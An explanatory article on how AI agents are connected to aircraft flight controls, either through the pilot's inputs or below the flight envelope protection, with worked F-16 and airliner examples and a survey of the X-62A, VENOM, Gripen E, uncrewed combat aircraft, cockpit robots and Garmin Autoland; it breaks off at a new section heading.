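# How an AI pilot should connect to an aircraft's controls: through the pilot's inputs, or below the flight envelope protection

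## What is flight envelope protection, and where can an AI connect to an aircraft's controls?

Flight envelope protection is software in an aircraft's flight computers that stops or discourages commands that would stall the aircraft, overstress it or take it outside its safe range of speeds. Engineers designed it for human pilots, whose commands always enter through the cockpit controls. An artificial intelligence (AI) system does not have to use those controls, so its builders must choose where to connect it. If its commands enter where a pilot's do, the protection treats them the same way. They can also enter further down, close to the control surfaces (the movable panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft), where the protection may not act. An AI connected there may be able to manoeuvre in ways the protection forbids, but it can also lose control of the aircraft in ways the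 protection would have prevented.

### The flight envelope

The pilot's handbook of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes four forces on an aircraft in flight: thrust forwards, drag backwards, lift and weight. The ratio of lift to weight is the load factor, measured in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight, where lift equals weight, and rises when the aircraft turns or pulls up, because the wing has to produce more lift. At 9 g, an 80-kilogram pilot presses into the seat with the weight of 720 kilograms, and the wings carry nine times their usual load. A banked wing uses part of its lift to pull the aircraft sideways, so it needs more total lift to hold altitude. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60°.

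Lift depends on airspeed and on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. This angle can be high even when the nose is level, if the aircraft is sinking quickly. Increasing the angle increases lift up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls and the wing stalls. Because the angle causes the stall, a hard enough pull can stall even a fast aircraft, though pilots often speak of a stalling speed. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the slowest speed at which a wing can hold *n* g is √*n* times its stalling speed in level flight. A 9 g turn therefore needs at least three times the level-flight stalling speed.

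These limits, together with the strength of the structure and the highest safe speed, define the flight envelope, which is the set of combinations of speed, altitude, load factor and angle of attack at which the aircraft is designed to fly.

Many fighters become difficult to control at angles of attack where the wing is still gaining lift. *Control-System Techniques for Improved Departure/Spin Resistance for Fighter Aircraft* (Nguyen, Gilbert and Ogburn, 1980), a NASA report, analyzes a representative fighter whose wing gained lift up to an angle of attack of about 30°. At low speed, its tail fin stopped holding the nose straight at about 16°. A little above 20°, the roll control reversed, so moving the stick right would roll the aircraft left. Without help, a pilot could not safely use much of the wing's lift, because flying at those angles risked a departure, the engineers' word for losing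 controlled flight, as in a spin.

### From the mission to the actuator

In older aircraft, cables and rods carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces, often with hydraulic assistance. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to the flight computers, which treat it as a request. They compare it with sensor readings and use a rule called the control law to calculate how far each surface should move.

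The F-16, an American single-engine fighter, was an early production aircraft of this kind. The pilot pulls the stick back to request a load factor and pushes it sideways to request a rate of roll. How far the tail must move to produce 5 g depends on speed, altitude and weight, and the computers work this out for the pilot. The F-16 also has relaxed static stability by design, which means the bare airframe has little or no natural tendency to return to a steady angle of attack. The control system supplies that tendency artificially, so an AI that replaced the F-16's control law would have to stabilise the aircraft as well as steer it.

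Suppose an AI has to get behind another aircraft, and to do so it must turn from north to east at 400 knots. The command passes through five layers. The rates below are order-of-magnitude figures and vary between aircraft.

| Layer | What the command looks like | Typical update rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mission task | Get behind that aircraft | Every few seconds, or less often |
| Heading, altitude and speed | Heading 090°, 20,000 feet, 400 knots | 1 to 10 times a second |
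| Stick-level request | 5 g, rolling right at 90° a second | 10 to 50 times a second |
| Surface deflection | Tail 6° nose-up, right aileron up | 50 to 100 times a second |
| Actuator | Open the hydraulic valve until the tail reaches its angle | Hundreds of times a second or more |

A level turn at 5 g needs a bank of about 78°, so the aircraft rolls for a little under a second and then pulls. It turns at about 13° a second and reaches the new heading about seven seconds later. The tail may receive several hundred separate commands in that time, though the task hardly changes.

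Flight envelope protection is usually part of the control law, which turns stick-level requests into surface deflections. Commands that enter above the protection pass through it, but those that enter below it are limited only by the machinery, such as how far and how fast the tail can move. The tail can stall the wing while staying well within its range of travel.

A high-level interface takes the AI's commands at the same point as the pilot's, as stick and throttle inputs, or above it, as a heading, an altitude and a speed. A low-level interface takes them below that point, closer to the control surfaces. A bypass is any route to the surfaces on which the standard protection does not act.

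### The F-16's limiter

*The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (Flight Test Safety Committee, 2022), a talk by a former F-16 programme manager who later flew for Airbus, explains how the test team chose the F-16's main limit. Flight tests showed that the aircraft's directional stability, its tendency to keep the nose pointing into the airflow, fell to zero at about 29° angle of attack. The team left a margin and set the limit for 1 g flight at 25.2°. At angles of attack up to 15°, the pilot can pull up to 9 g. Beyond 15°, the permitted load factor falls as the angle increases, until the limiter holds the aircraft at about 25°.

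In a simplified example of how this affects a command, the permitted load factor is 9 g up to an angle of attack of 15°, then falls linearly to 1 g at 25°. The aircraft is flying at a speed where each degree of angle of attack produces 0.3 g. The pilot, or an AI connected at the stick, pulls fully back, which requests 9 g.

To make 9 g at this speed, the wing would need an angle of attack (α) of 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30°, one degree past the point where directional stability disappears. As the nose comes up, the load factor rises as *n* = 0.3α, while the permitted maximum falls as *n* = 9 − 0.8(α − 15). The two are equal at about 19° and 5.7 g. The control law stops the nose from pitching up any further, and the aircraft flies a 5.7 g turn with the stick still fully back.

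The same stick movement produces different results at different speeds. When the aircraft flies about 40% faster, each degree of angle of attack gives 0.6 g, so 15° is enough for 9 g and the protection allows the full request. At a little over a third of the original speed, 25° gives only 1 g, just enough to hold the aircraft up. A fixed cap on either load factor or angle of attack alone would not be enough, because a slow wing stalls long before it can overload the structure, while a fast aircraft can break its wings at an angle well below the stall.

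If the AI instead sends its command one layer lower, as a tail angle, the command bypasses the limiter. Nguyen and colleagues describe a fighter with relaxed stability whose pitching moments balanced at an angle of attack of 66° when the tail was deflected fully nose-up. Holding that deflection without a limiter could take a similar aircraft far beyond the stall, to more than three times the roughly 19° that a maximum-turn command at the stick gives in the example above. Recovery is also difficult, because the same fighter had a second balance point near 60° with the tail fully nose-down.

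Even with the limiter working, load factor and angle of attack are not the only things it has to manage. A fighter carries most of its mass along its fuselage, rather like a dumbbell. If it rolls about its direction of flight with the nose raised, the two ends tend to swing outwards, and the nose rises further. Nguyen and colleagues give the pitching moment as

*M* = ½ (*I*z − *I*x) *p*² sin 2α

where *p* is the roll rate and the two *I* terms measure how hard the aircraft is to turn about its vertical and lengthwise axes. Doubling the roll rate quadruples the moment. In their simulator a pilot applied full roll at 25°. The limiter drove the tail fully nose-down, the angle of attack still climbed past 30°, and in the loss of control that followed it reached 68°. *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, which used wind-tunnel data on the F-16, had the same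 outcome: the simulated aircraft resisted the classic sideways departure and was susceptible to pitch departures during rapid rolling.

The remedy was to limit roll as well. In the simulator, the revised control law reduced the permitted roll rate according to airspeed, angle of attack, the current roll rate and how much tail movement remained. When the pilot held full stick through the same roll, the angle of attack now stayed within 25° and the nose swung no more than 3° to the side. The production F-16's limits also vary with flight conditions and load. Its normal maximum roll rate of about 300° a second falls at high angles of attack and low speeds, the rudder's travel falls to zero at a 26° angle of attack whatever the pilot does with the pedals, and a cockpit switch tightens the limits when the aircraft carries heavy loads under its wings. Engineers who want to connect an AI below this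 protection and still keep it would have to rebuild these dependencies as well as the maximum values.

These limits reduce maneuverability. An angle-of-attack limit set below the angle of greatest lift takes away some of the aircraft's turning ability. The limiter also prevents the pilot from quickly flicking the nose to an extreme angle, which can be useful in combat, and it makes the nose respond sluggishly near the boundary because it slows the movement early to avoid overshooting. A pilot can still defeat the protection by climbing steeply until the aircraft is so slow that the tail has too little airflow to be effective. A pilot's account in Twin & Turbine (2022) describes checking the limiter in a similar way, by pulling the F-16 into a 60° climb at low power and watching the angle of attack rise as the aircraft slows. When the flight computers intervene, a tone sounds and the tail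 moves, but the stick does not. An AI connected at the stick would have no direct sign of the intervention unless its designers gave it the tail's position or a signal that the limiter was active.

NASA's engineers thought the trade was well worth making for this class of aircraft. In a 1976 study of a lightweight fighter prototype, Gilbert, Nguyen and Vangunst found that the limiter was necessary to avoid sudden excursions at high angles of attack. The study used human pilots in a simulator, so it doesn't show whether a well-trained AI could keep to the same boundary without the limiter.

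### Hard and soft limits

Airliner designers make the same kind of choice with less extreme limits, and the two largest manufacturers chose differently. Nobody can override a hard limit from the normal controls, while a pilot can override a soft limit with extra force or a deliberate action.

Airbus uses hard limits. Its fly-by-wire aircraft operate under several control laws, which SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists as normal, alternate and direct, with a mechanical backup. Under normal law, which applies in everyday flight, the pilot uses the sidestick to request a load factor and a roll rate, much as in the F-16. The computers keep the aircraft between −1 and +2.5 g, between 15° nose-down and 30° nose-up, and within 67° of bank. A level turn at 2.5 g needs about 66° of bank, so the load factor and bank limits nearly coincide. The computers also keep the angle of attack below the stall,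 and at a certain angle of attack the engines go to full power regardless of the thrust lever position.

Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Aviation Today (1999) reported that as the pilot approaches a limit, warnings sound and light up and the controls get heavier. A pilot who has reason to continue can push past the limit. This is justified partly by the strength of the airframe. The same article noted that an airliner with a 2.5 g design load has a 50% structural safety factor, which suggests it could survive about 3.8 g. A hard limit prevents the pilot from using that extra margin in an emergency.

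The argument for a hard limit is that pilots can use all the performance it allows without hesitating. In 1999 three visiting pilots, including the Flight Test Safety Committee speaker, flew an Airbus A330 to compare ways of escaping from rising ground. Pulling the stick fully back raised the nose at about 6° a second, and the aircraft spent 5.3 seconds below its starting height. With a gentler pull of about 3° a second, the technique airlines wanted for all aircraft types, it spent 7.8 seconds below that height. By the time the aircraft regained its starting height with the gentler pull, it was 115 feet higher with the full pull. Without a limiter, few pilots would risk pulling that hard so close to a stall.

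Airbus (2023) states that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. The figure comes from a manufacturer, and those aircraft also have newer displays, engines and warning systems than the ones they replaced, so envelope protection can explain only part of the drop.

A hard limit restricts an AI's commands exactly as it restricts a person's. A soft limit like the 777's works by making the wheel harder for the pilot to move, which an AI that sends electrical signals would not feel. Its designers would have to replace that resistance with something else, perhaps a fixed stop or a separate command that the AI must send before it may go further, or the soft limit would not restrict the AI at all.

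### Level of command and protection are separate questions

How detailed an AI pilot's commands are is separate from whether a limit stands between those commands and the control surfaces. Both high-level and low-level commands can be either protected or unprotected. Arguments about AI pilots often treat "high-level" as meaning protected and "low-level" as meaning unprotected. This is usually accurate on a modern fly-by-wire aircraft, because the protection happens to sit just below the stick.

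| | A protective limit acts on the commands | No protective limit acts on the commands |
|---|---|---|
| **High-level interface** | An AI sends stick inputs to an F-16. It requests 9 g and gets what the limiter permits. | An AI moves the stick of a T-38 jet trainer, which has no fly-by-wire and no limiter. |
| **Low-level interface** | An AI sends surface angles, and a limiter placed beneath it reduces any that would take the aircraft past its limits. | Commands go straight to the F-16's tail, as when a pilot holds the manual pitch override switch. |

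The F-16's designers included the override switch as a deliberate bypass. It gives the pilot direct control of the tail to recover from a deep stall, a stable condition at very high angle of attack in which the normal control law works against recovery.

The F-16's rudder already works somewhat like a low-level interface with a limit beneath it. The pilot commands the rudder with the pedals, and the computers cut the available travel to zero as the angle of attack approaches 26°. A limiter for an AI could limit the tail in the same way. The AI would send an angle, a simpler program would check it against the aircraft's speed, roll rate and angle of attack, and the actuator would receive either that angle or a smaller one. The AI would keep fine control of the surfaces in ordinary flight and lose it only near the edge of the flight envelope. The limiter would have to act within hundredths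 of a second and deal with the rolling problem that Nguyen and colleagues found.

How much the missing protection matters in the top right cell depends on the airframe. The T-38 has flown for some sixty years with an excellent safety record. The Flight Test Safety Committee speaker says that it will not depart from controlled flight, though many people have tried to make it, because it has a large fin, a small rudder and a small tail surface that cannot force the aircraft into much trouble. The F-4, an older fighter, had some artificial damping but handled much worse. At high angles of attack, its pilots had to keep the stick centred from side to side and roll with the rudder. When the speaker flew it operationally, loss-of-control accidents happened about once every two months. An AI controlling either aircraft through the stick would have the same kind of interface, but a bad command would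 be much more dangerous in the F-4.

An aircraft can also lose its protections mid-flight without any change to how the AI is connected. Airbus's normal-law protections survive any single system failure, but according to Airbus, some or all of them can be lost after certain combinations of failures. Alternate law drops some of the limits, and direct law drops them all and ties surface movement directly to the stick. Protection can also be missing without any failure, even for a command as high-level as levelling off at a selected altitude. On an early A330, the autopilot had no angle-of-attack protection during that manoeuvre, which contributed to the loss of a test aircraft and its crew.

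An AI trained only under normal law could correctly learn that full back stick is safe. If a failure then removed the angle-of-attack limit, the same command through the same connection could stall the aircraft.

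## How have AI-flown aircraft been connected in practice?

On the aircraft whose connections are public, the AI commands the same things a pilot would, such as a load factor and a roll rate, or something broader, such as a heading and an altitude. As far as is publicly known, none of them takes control-surface angles directly from an AI. They differ more in how they process the commands. A standard F-16 would run them through its limiter. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents have flown since 2022, runs them through a second set of computers with limits of their own. The builders of several newer aircraft have published little about how the AI's commands reach the control surfaces.

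In this field, an agent is a program, usually a trained neural network, that reads the aircraft's state many times a second and chooses the next command.

### The path through the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a two-seat F-16, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft first flew in 1992 as VISTA, a flying simulator that engineers could program to handle like other aircraft. By 2001 it had imitated the F-22 fighter, India's Light Combat Aircraft and the X-38, a prototype NASA spacecraft, according to *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing from the school and the contractor that operated the aircraft.

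The aircraft can handle like other aircraft because it carries an extra set of flight computers, the variable-stability system, which can move the control surfaces in place of the normal F-16 control law. The Air Force renamed the aircraft in 2021 as part of an upgrade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* lists the main changes as a new version of the variable-stability system and two Lockheed Martin programs, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS) and the Model Following Algorithm. Together they let an AI fly the aircraft through the simulator.

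The most detailed public account of the upgraded path comes from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, who flew a safety program on the X-62A in September 2024 with a human at the controls. Combined with the older briefing, it gives this sequence for a command:

1. The agent reads the aircraft's state and sends a request, for example 5 g and a roll to the right at 90° a second.
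2. SACS translates the request. It converts the load factor into a pitch rate, which is how fast the nose should rise, and the roll rate goes on unchanged.
3. The variable-stability computers work out how far each surface must move to produce those rates. The Model Following Algorithm makes the real aircraft respond as a chosen simulated aircraft would.
4. The F-16's original flight control computer receives the actuator commands. The 2001 diagram has five of them, which fits the F-16's two tail surfaces, two flaperons (the moving panels on the wings) and rudder. The throttle command is separate.
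5. The actuators move the surfaces, sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step is based on the 2001 briefing, and the upgrade may have changed its details, but the basic arrangement survived. Calspan, which supports the aircraft, reports in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) that the new variable-stability software works alongside the original flight control computer.

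The conversion in the second step depends on speed. In a steady level turn,

*q* = (*g*/*V*)(*n* − 1/*n*)

where *q* is the pitch rate in radians a second, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *V* is the speed and *n* is the load factor. A 5 g turn needs about 13° a second at 400 knots and about 17.5° a second at 300 knots. If the aircraft held that second pitch rate at 550 knots, it would pull almost 9 g. A limit on pitch rate alone therefore can't protect the structure. Somewhere along the path, the conversion or a separate monitor has to take account of load factor.

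The simulated aircraft in the third step makes it harder to say what counts as a low-level command. Thurling and Landers used the example of HiMAT, a small NASA research drone with canards, which are control surfaces ahead of the wing. VISTA has no canards, so when the simulated drone's canards moved, the computers used VISTA's own surfaces to reproduce the pitching the canards would have caused. So an agent could send surface angles to the simulated aircraft without choosing the angle of any real surface.

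The commands that the AI agents send are less well documented. Que Harris, Lockheed's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, explained in a video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that agents send commands as if to the simulated model of VISTA. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a ground simulation of VISTA in which a neural network chose the throttle setting, roll rate and load factor. An F-16 pilot requests almost exactly the same things with the stick and throttle. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, planned a hypothetical AI flight test on VISTA or a similarly equipped Learjet. Their design allowed commands at several levels, from the inner control loop up to navigation. The evidence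 best supports the view that the X-62A's agents sent stick-level requests, though different agents may have used different levels.

### What replaces the F-16's limiter

A standard F-16 and an X-62A with its variable-stability system engaged can process the same request differently. In the standard aircraft, the normal control law calculates the surface movements and applies its limiter, whereas in the X-62A the variable-stability system calculates them. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* quotes Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, as saying that this system and SACS are "completely independent of the flight control system".

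The simulator has narrower limits. In 2001 they were +6.8 and −2.44 g, compared with the F-16's usual maximum of 9 g. The briefing's chart of the envelope also shows a boundary at an angle of attack of 16°. According to The Air Current, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controller and gives control to the safety pilot when the aircraft approaches any of more than 200 monitored limits. The normal F-16 control law, which has its own limiter, then takes over again.

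The X-62A uses a high-level interface but appears to bypass the standard protection, which it replaces with a different one. This makes it a poor example of either stick-level commands keeping an aircraft's normal limits or an AI flying without limits.

The simulated aircraft may also have limits built into it. One configuration on a cockpit menu in the 2001 briefing has a +6/−2 g limit. Cotting explained that the X-62A flies a simulated F-16 even when the aircraft under test is an F-16, because individual real F-16s vary slightly in performance. The Air Force has not said whether the version the agents fly includes a copy of the angle-of-attack limiter. If it does, an agent that pulls too hard would reach that limit well before a safety trip.

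The separation also lets engineers change the software quickly. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a leaflet for prospective users, says that the simulation system is not critical to safe flight, so engineers can change it without lengthy verification. A safety pilot and a monitor with four redundant channels back it up. On 9 December 2022, two completely different AIs flew the aircraft less than two hours apart. If the agents had run inside the F-16's own flight control computer, a mistake in an update could have taken away the controls the safety pilot relied on.

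That pilot sits in the rear cockpit, which has all the primary controls. At the end of 2022, only three people were qualified for the job. The person in the front seat needs no flying qualification and is usually an engineer. The pilot first brings the aircraft to the right height and speed, the engineer loads the simulated aircraft, and the pilot engages it. The engineer then loads an agent from a tablet and hands control to it by pushing a button.

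### From simulated opponents to live targets

The agents learned to fight in simulation as part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They beat human pilots five times out of five. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) notes that nobody had yet trained those agents to follow the rules human pilots observe, including the ones that stop a pilot breaking the jet. The agents had to learn to fight within limits before flying in a real aircraft, because they couldn't use tactics there that pull more g than the airframe allows.

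The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 AI flights on the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. The DARPA agents practised close-range fighting, and the laboratory's agents flew navigation tasks and longer-range engagements. Every opponent was simulated. I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* reports more than 17 hours under AI control. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran the DARPA programme, told Breaking Defense that the flights had shown no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

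In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in a little over a second. Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software across 21 test flights.

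The safety pilots never used their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably when close to another aircraft, but it doesn't account for any automatic disconnections. The public doesn't know who won because Hefron withheld the results as classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The flights therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI connected in this way fights better than a person.

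In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat while AI agents manoeuvred against an adversary aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during several of the test runs.

In Have Remy, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, students at the Test Pilot School flew a missile-evasion agent through more than 100 test points. The students had helped define the scenario, which required manoeuvres at the limits of VISTA's flight envelope, and the agent had trained on billions of simulated missions. The Aviationist, an aviation news site, reports that Lockheed described the agent as the first of its own AI systems to have "direct control of the aircraft" on the X-62A. This does not necessarily mean that the agent was connected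 directly to the control surfaces, because SACS is designed to sit between an agent and the layers below. The students also assessed software that monitors whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. Such software could detect a change in behaviour even when all the agent's commands are within limits.

In April 2026, an agent in a programme called HAVE HEAT flew intercepts using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier agents had used simulated target data. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, which finds other aircraft by their heat, and the agent used its measurements to steer towards a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts across eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. The company does not give the number of attempts, so a success rate can't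 be calculated. The live sensor also adds a risk that flight envelope limits don't address, because if the pod gives the wrong position for the target, the agent can fly to the wrong place smoothly and at a modest load factor.

HAVE HOLIDAYS ran at the same time and tested how well the X-62A could take in equipment and software from outside suppliers. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers installed a third-party agent and tested rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits set by its users. Such limits could differ between missions, as an altitude floor might, whereas the F-16's angle-of-attack limit follows from its aerodynamics. The Air Force has not published which limits it used or where in the control path the rules act. Their position would matter with a third-party agent, because a rule inside the agent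 is only as trustworthy as the supplier's code, while a rule that acts on the agent's output applies regardless of who wrote the agent.

### VENOM: ordinary F-16s with an added kit

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much test flying the Air Force can do and rules out tests with several AI-flown aircraft in formation. VENOM, a joint programme of the Air Force and DARPA, is converting six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with an add-on kit. King (2026) reports in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* that check flights began in June 2026 and that an agent first controlled one of the aircraft in the air in July. A pilot is always on board and can start or stop the AI. King describes one test pilot flying solo, so there may be no engineer in a second seat to manage the agent.

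The kit includes an auto-throttle. In a standard F-16, the flight control computers move the surfaces, but the pilot sets the thrust by hand. An AI that controlled only the surfaces could not manage the aircraft's speed. A hard turn creates a lot of drag, so the aircraft would soon lose the speed it needs to keep turning hard.

Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who managed the programme for DARPA (2026), said the team had automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". A cockpit switch transfers control between the pilot and the AI. DARPA calls the kit's connection to the flight controls "novel" but has not published where the AI's commands enter. If they enter ahead of the unchanged control law, the F-16's limiter acts on them as it would on a pilot's commands. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) states that the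 flight control computer handles the control surfaces, which would fit this arrangement. However, this statement seems to be the outlet's interpretation of the official descriptions.

*Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* (King) contains the clearest public statement about limits. In it, Maj. Trent McMullen, of the squadron responsible, describes a test that the Air Force planned before the first flight. Engineers would run the hardware inside an F-16 simulator to confirm that the AI's commands could not "break the aircraft or pilot". The aircraft had to stay within its flight envelope whatever the AI commanded. The pilot needs separate consideration because a person can lose consciousness at a load factor that the airframe survives.

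This is a stronger requirement than showing that a particular agent flies well. If it is met, engineers can swap agents freely, because the aircraft's safety no longer depends on what the agent has learned. It is also harder to establish, because commands that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together, like the roll that defeated the limiter in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator. A convincing test would have to combine roll, pull and rudder across the full range of speeds and loadings, and it would depend on how well the simulator reproduces the aircraft near a stall. King wrote that ground testing would follow once engineers had examined and cleared these tests. The aircraft has since flown, but the Air Force has not published the results.

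### Gripen E

Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, has flown AI agents on the Gripen E, its current production fighter. The first was Centaur, built by the German defence software company Helsing. In May and June 2025, Centaur flew the aircraft in three tests of combat beyond visual range, where the opponents are too far apart to see each other. In the last test, the opponent was a real Gripen D. A pilot was on board, and the agent signalled to the pilot when to fire. Saab later flew an agent it had built itself, as Sällström (2026) reports in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*, which also mentions the Helsing flights.

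*Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that Saab announced its own agents on 3 November 2026. They trained on millions of hours of simulated flying, and one of them controlled a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* adds that Saab needed no dedicated experimental aircraft, because the Gripen E's software architecture allows new AI software to run on the operational fighter. Saab intends the agents either to support a pilot in the cockpit or to fly an uncrewed aircraft.

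The Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so Saab can change the tactical software often without altering the flight-critical part. An agent on the tactical side could send requests to the flight control system and let that system enforce the limits. Saab has not said whether its agents work this way or what form their commands take. Reports of the 2026 flights also don't mention who was on board. Combat beyond visual range depends largely on when to turn, climb, dive or fire, so there is no reason to assume from the task alone that the agent needed to command anything more detailed than a heading, altitude and speed.

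### Uncrewed aircraft with two kinds of software

The US Air Force is using a similar separation in buying its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, new uncrewed fighters that will fly alongside crewed ones. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A, and both first flew in 2025. Each manufacturer supplies the flight software, which stabilises its aircraft and keeps it within limits. Another company supplies the mission software, which decides where the aircraft should go and how to respond to an opponent. By early 2026 the Air Force had paired software from Collins Aerospace with the General Atomics aircraft and software from Shield AI with Anduril's. A government-owned standard defines how the two kinds of software communicate.

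To cut off a target, the mission software might request a turn east at 400 knots. The flight software then chooses the bank, load factor and surface movements. If the requested turn is tighter than the aircraft can safely make, the flight software can fly the tightest turn it permits and report the difference. The company that wrote the mission software doesn't need to know the wing's stall angle, and the Air Force can move that software to another aircraft with a different stall angle.

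This is a high-level interface with the envelope protection beneath it, and the aircraft has no cockpit for commands to pass through. The detailed message standard is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the mission software can request a particular load factor or only a route. Routes may be enough for the early aircraft, which The Aviationist expects to taxi, take off, patrol along preset waypoints and land by themselves, and to contribute sensing and weapons release in combat.

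An aircraft with nobody on board has no safety pilot to disconnect faulty mission software and fly home. The flight software has to do this instead, for example by ignoring the mission software and following a preset route back to base. The two therefore have to stay separate even when one of them fails.

### Robots at the cockpit controls

One way to connect an AI through the pilot's inputs is to build a machine that physically moves the controls. DZYNE Technologies developed ROBOpilot with the Air Force Research Laboratory to replace the pilot's seat in a light aircraft. Its cameras read the instruments, and its actuators turn the yoke, push the pedals and move the throttle. In August 2019 it flew a 1968 Cessna 206 for two hours over Utah with nobody on board. Technicians can remove it and put the seat back, so the aircraft needs no permanent changes.

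PIBOT, from the Korean research university KAIST, is a humanoid robot that sits in an ordinary pilot's seat and works the controls and switches with its hands. Its developers use language models to help it process flight manuals and emergency procedures. When KAIST presented it in 2023, it had flown in a simulator, and the developers planned to try it next in a real light aircraft.

Each robot gets the same protection that the aircraft gives a human pilot. In the Cessna, that is almost none, because the yoke moves the surfaces through cables. A robot that pulls back too far will stall the aircraft, as an AI moving the stick of a T-38 could. In an Airbus, the hard limits would apply to the same robot without any extra work by its designers. In a Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near a soft limit, and a robot's arm, unlike an electrical signal, would have to push against that resistance.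 Designers could make the arm too weak to pass the limit, or program the robot to stop when it measures the extra resistance.

The robot is slower and less precise than an electrical connection, because its command has to pass through a motor, an arm and the play in the controls before it reaches the point where an electrical command could have entered. This matters little on a flight across Utah, but it would matter in a dogfight, and even more if the AI had to stabilise an aircraft like the F-16 by itself.

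### Garmin Autoland

Autoland, from the American avionics maker Garmin, is in use on civil aircraft carrying passengers. It lands the aircraft if the pilot becomes unable to fly. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. Autoland picks an airport based on distance, weather, runway length and fuel. It then announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

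Autoland works through the autopilot. It sets the path and speed, the autopilot works out the pitch and bank needed, and electric motors (servos) move the same control runs as the pilot's yoke. An auto-throttle sets the power. The aircraft has no fly-by-wire limiter below the servos, but the autopilot only makes gentle manoeuvres, well inside the flight envelope. Anyone can take over by pressing the autopilot's disconnect button. Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado and the system landed it near Denver.

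Autoland follows rules that engineers wrote, and no part of it learned to fly by trial and error, so its record is not evidence that a learned agent would be as reliable. It does show that an automatic pilot can manage an entire emergency landing with broad commands alone, without choosing the angle of any control surface.

### The systems compared

| System | Where the AI's commands enter | What stands between them and the surfaces | On board | What has flown |
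|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A VISTA | SACS, probably as stick-level requests | Variable-stability computers with narrower limits and safety trips; the standard limiter appears not to act until the AI disconnects | Safety pilot in the rear, usually an engineer in front | AI flights from December 2022; dogfights with a crewed F-16 in 2023; missile evasion and 27 live intercepts reported in 2026 |
| VENOM F-16s | Not public | Unchanged F-16 core software; whether all commands pass through its limiter is not public | Pilot with an on/off switch for the AI | First agent-controlled flights in July 2026 |
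| Gripen E | Not public | Not public | Pilot in 2025; not stated for Saab's own agent | Combat scenarios beyond visual range with Helsing's agent (2025) and Saab's (reported 2026) |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | At the boundary between mission and flight software; exact commands not public | The manufacturer's flight software | Nobody | Two prototype designs, both flying since 2025 |
| ROBOpilot | Yoke, pedals and throttle, moved physically | Control cables, no limiter | Nobody | Two-hour flight in a Cessna 206, 2019 |
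| PIBOT | Cockpit controls, moved physically | Whatever protection the aircraft has | The robot, in a pilot's seat | Simulator only, as of 2023 |
| Garmin Autoland (written rules, no learned agent) | Above the autopilot, as a path and speed | The autopilot's own limits, then servos | Passengers, and a pilot who may be incapacitated | Certified in 2020; first emergency landing in December 2025 |

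## How does the level of command affect how well an AI learns to fly?

An AI usually takes less time to learn to fly when other software handles the control surfaces, and what it learned in a simulator works more reliably on a real aircraft. Direct control of motors or surfaces has sometimes given better performance, but only where the developers modelled the aircraft and its delays carefully.

Developers usually train such an AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands, mostly in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results. Over millions of attempts, the program becomes more likely to choose the commands that led to higher rewards. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing commands a policy.

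### What changes as the commands get more detailed

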